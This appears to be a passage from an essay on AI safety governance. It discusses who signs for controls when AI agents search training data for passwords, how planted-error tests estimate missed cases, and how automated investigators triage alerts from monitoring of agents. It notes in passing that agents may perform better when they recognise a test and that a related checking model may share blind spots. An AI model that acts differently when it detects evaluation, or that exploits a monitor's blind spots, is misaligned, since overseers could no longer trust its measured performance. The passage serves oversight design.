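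If employees who are not on an approved list contact Apollo's assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet. A register would give assessors an obvious starting list of people to interview, since anyone who owns a hazard or a control should be available.

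### When AI agents do the work and a person signs

At Harbottle, AI agents searched the 212,000 training tasks for passwords, and the head of training data signed the result, though no one had read all the tasks. Real developers are also moving toward using agents for this kind of work. OpenAI recommends using agents, together with manual review, to clean training data, and it expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models (Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026)).

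An AI system cannot hold a duty, so the head of training data remains the control owner even when a model does the search. As with any search, she can sign for how it was done, but not that it found everything. To sign for how this one was done, she identifies the model, its version and instructions, how she checked its work, and the results of that check.

Reading a sample, the obvious check, can easily miss rare mistakes. If she reads 300 tasks that the agents had passed and finds no passwords, the rule of three says that up to 1% of the tasks, or about 2,100, could still contain one. To lower that upper limit to 20 tasks, she would have to read about 32,000 without finding any passwords. At five minutes each, this would take about 2,650 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work.

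Planting errors works better here. She hides 100 passwords among the tasks without telling the agents, and they find 97. If they find real passwords at the same rate, the 18 real ones they found are 97% of the total:

18 / 0.97 = 18.6

So the agents have probably missed about one real password. Even if their true success rate is only 91%, which a sample of 100 cannot rule out, they have missed about two. The estimate depends on the planted passwords being as hard to find as the real ones, and it is worthless if she hid hers in obvious places. The agents may search harder if they recognise a test, and a checking model closely related to Tarn-2 may share its blind spots. Her signed statement should therefore explain how she chose the hiding places and why she trusted the checking model.

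Alerts raise a different difficulty because they come so fast. OpenAI's monitoring passes possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and escalate likely violations to people. Suppose Harbottle does the same and gets 400 alerts in an eight-hour shift. If Solberg had to sign for every one, she would have 72 seconds each, and her signature would mean little. It is more honest to let the software close the clear cases under a written rule and make one person responsible for that rule. The log would record that an automated investigator closed alert 212 under rule 6, which Solberg approved on 20 February. She would also reopen a random sample every day, always including some alerts about actions that could do serious damage.

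Human review can also take much longer than managers expect. Maynard, who wrote the paper on orphan risks, first spent two days working on a version with Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. He thought it fell short of his standards, so he spent three more days rewriting it without the model until he was happy with it. He later wondered whether his version was better. He was an expert working on one paper in his own field, and he could take as long as he liked.

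Harbottle's head of training data will have a start date to meet, so the plan must allow time for her check and she must be free to refuse. If she refuses and the chief technology officer restarts the run anyway, the register should record the decision under his name, along with her objection. Her signature also expires when Harbottle replaces the searching model with a newer version, because the old model was the one that found 97 of the 100 passwords.
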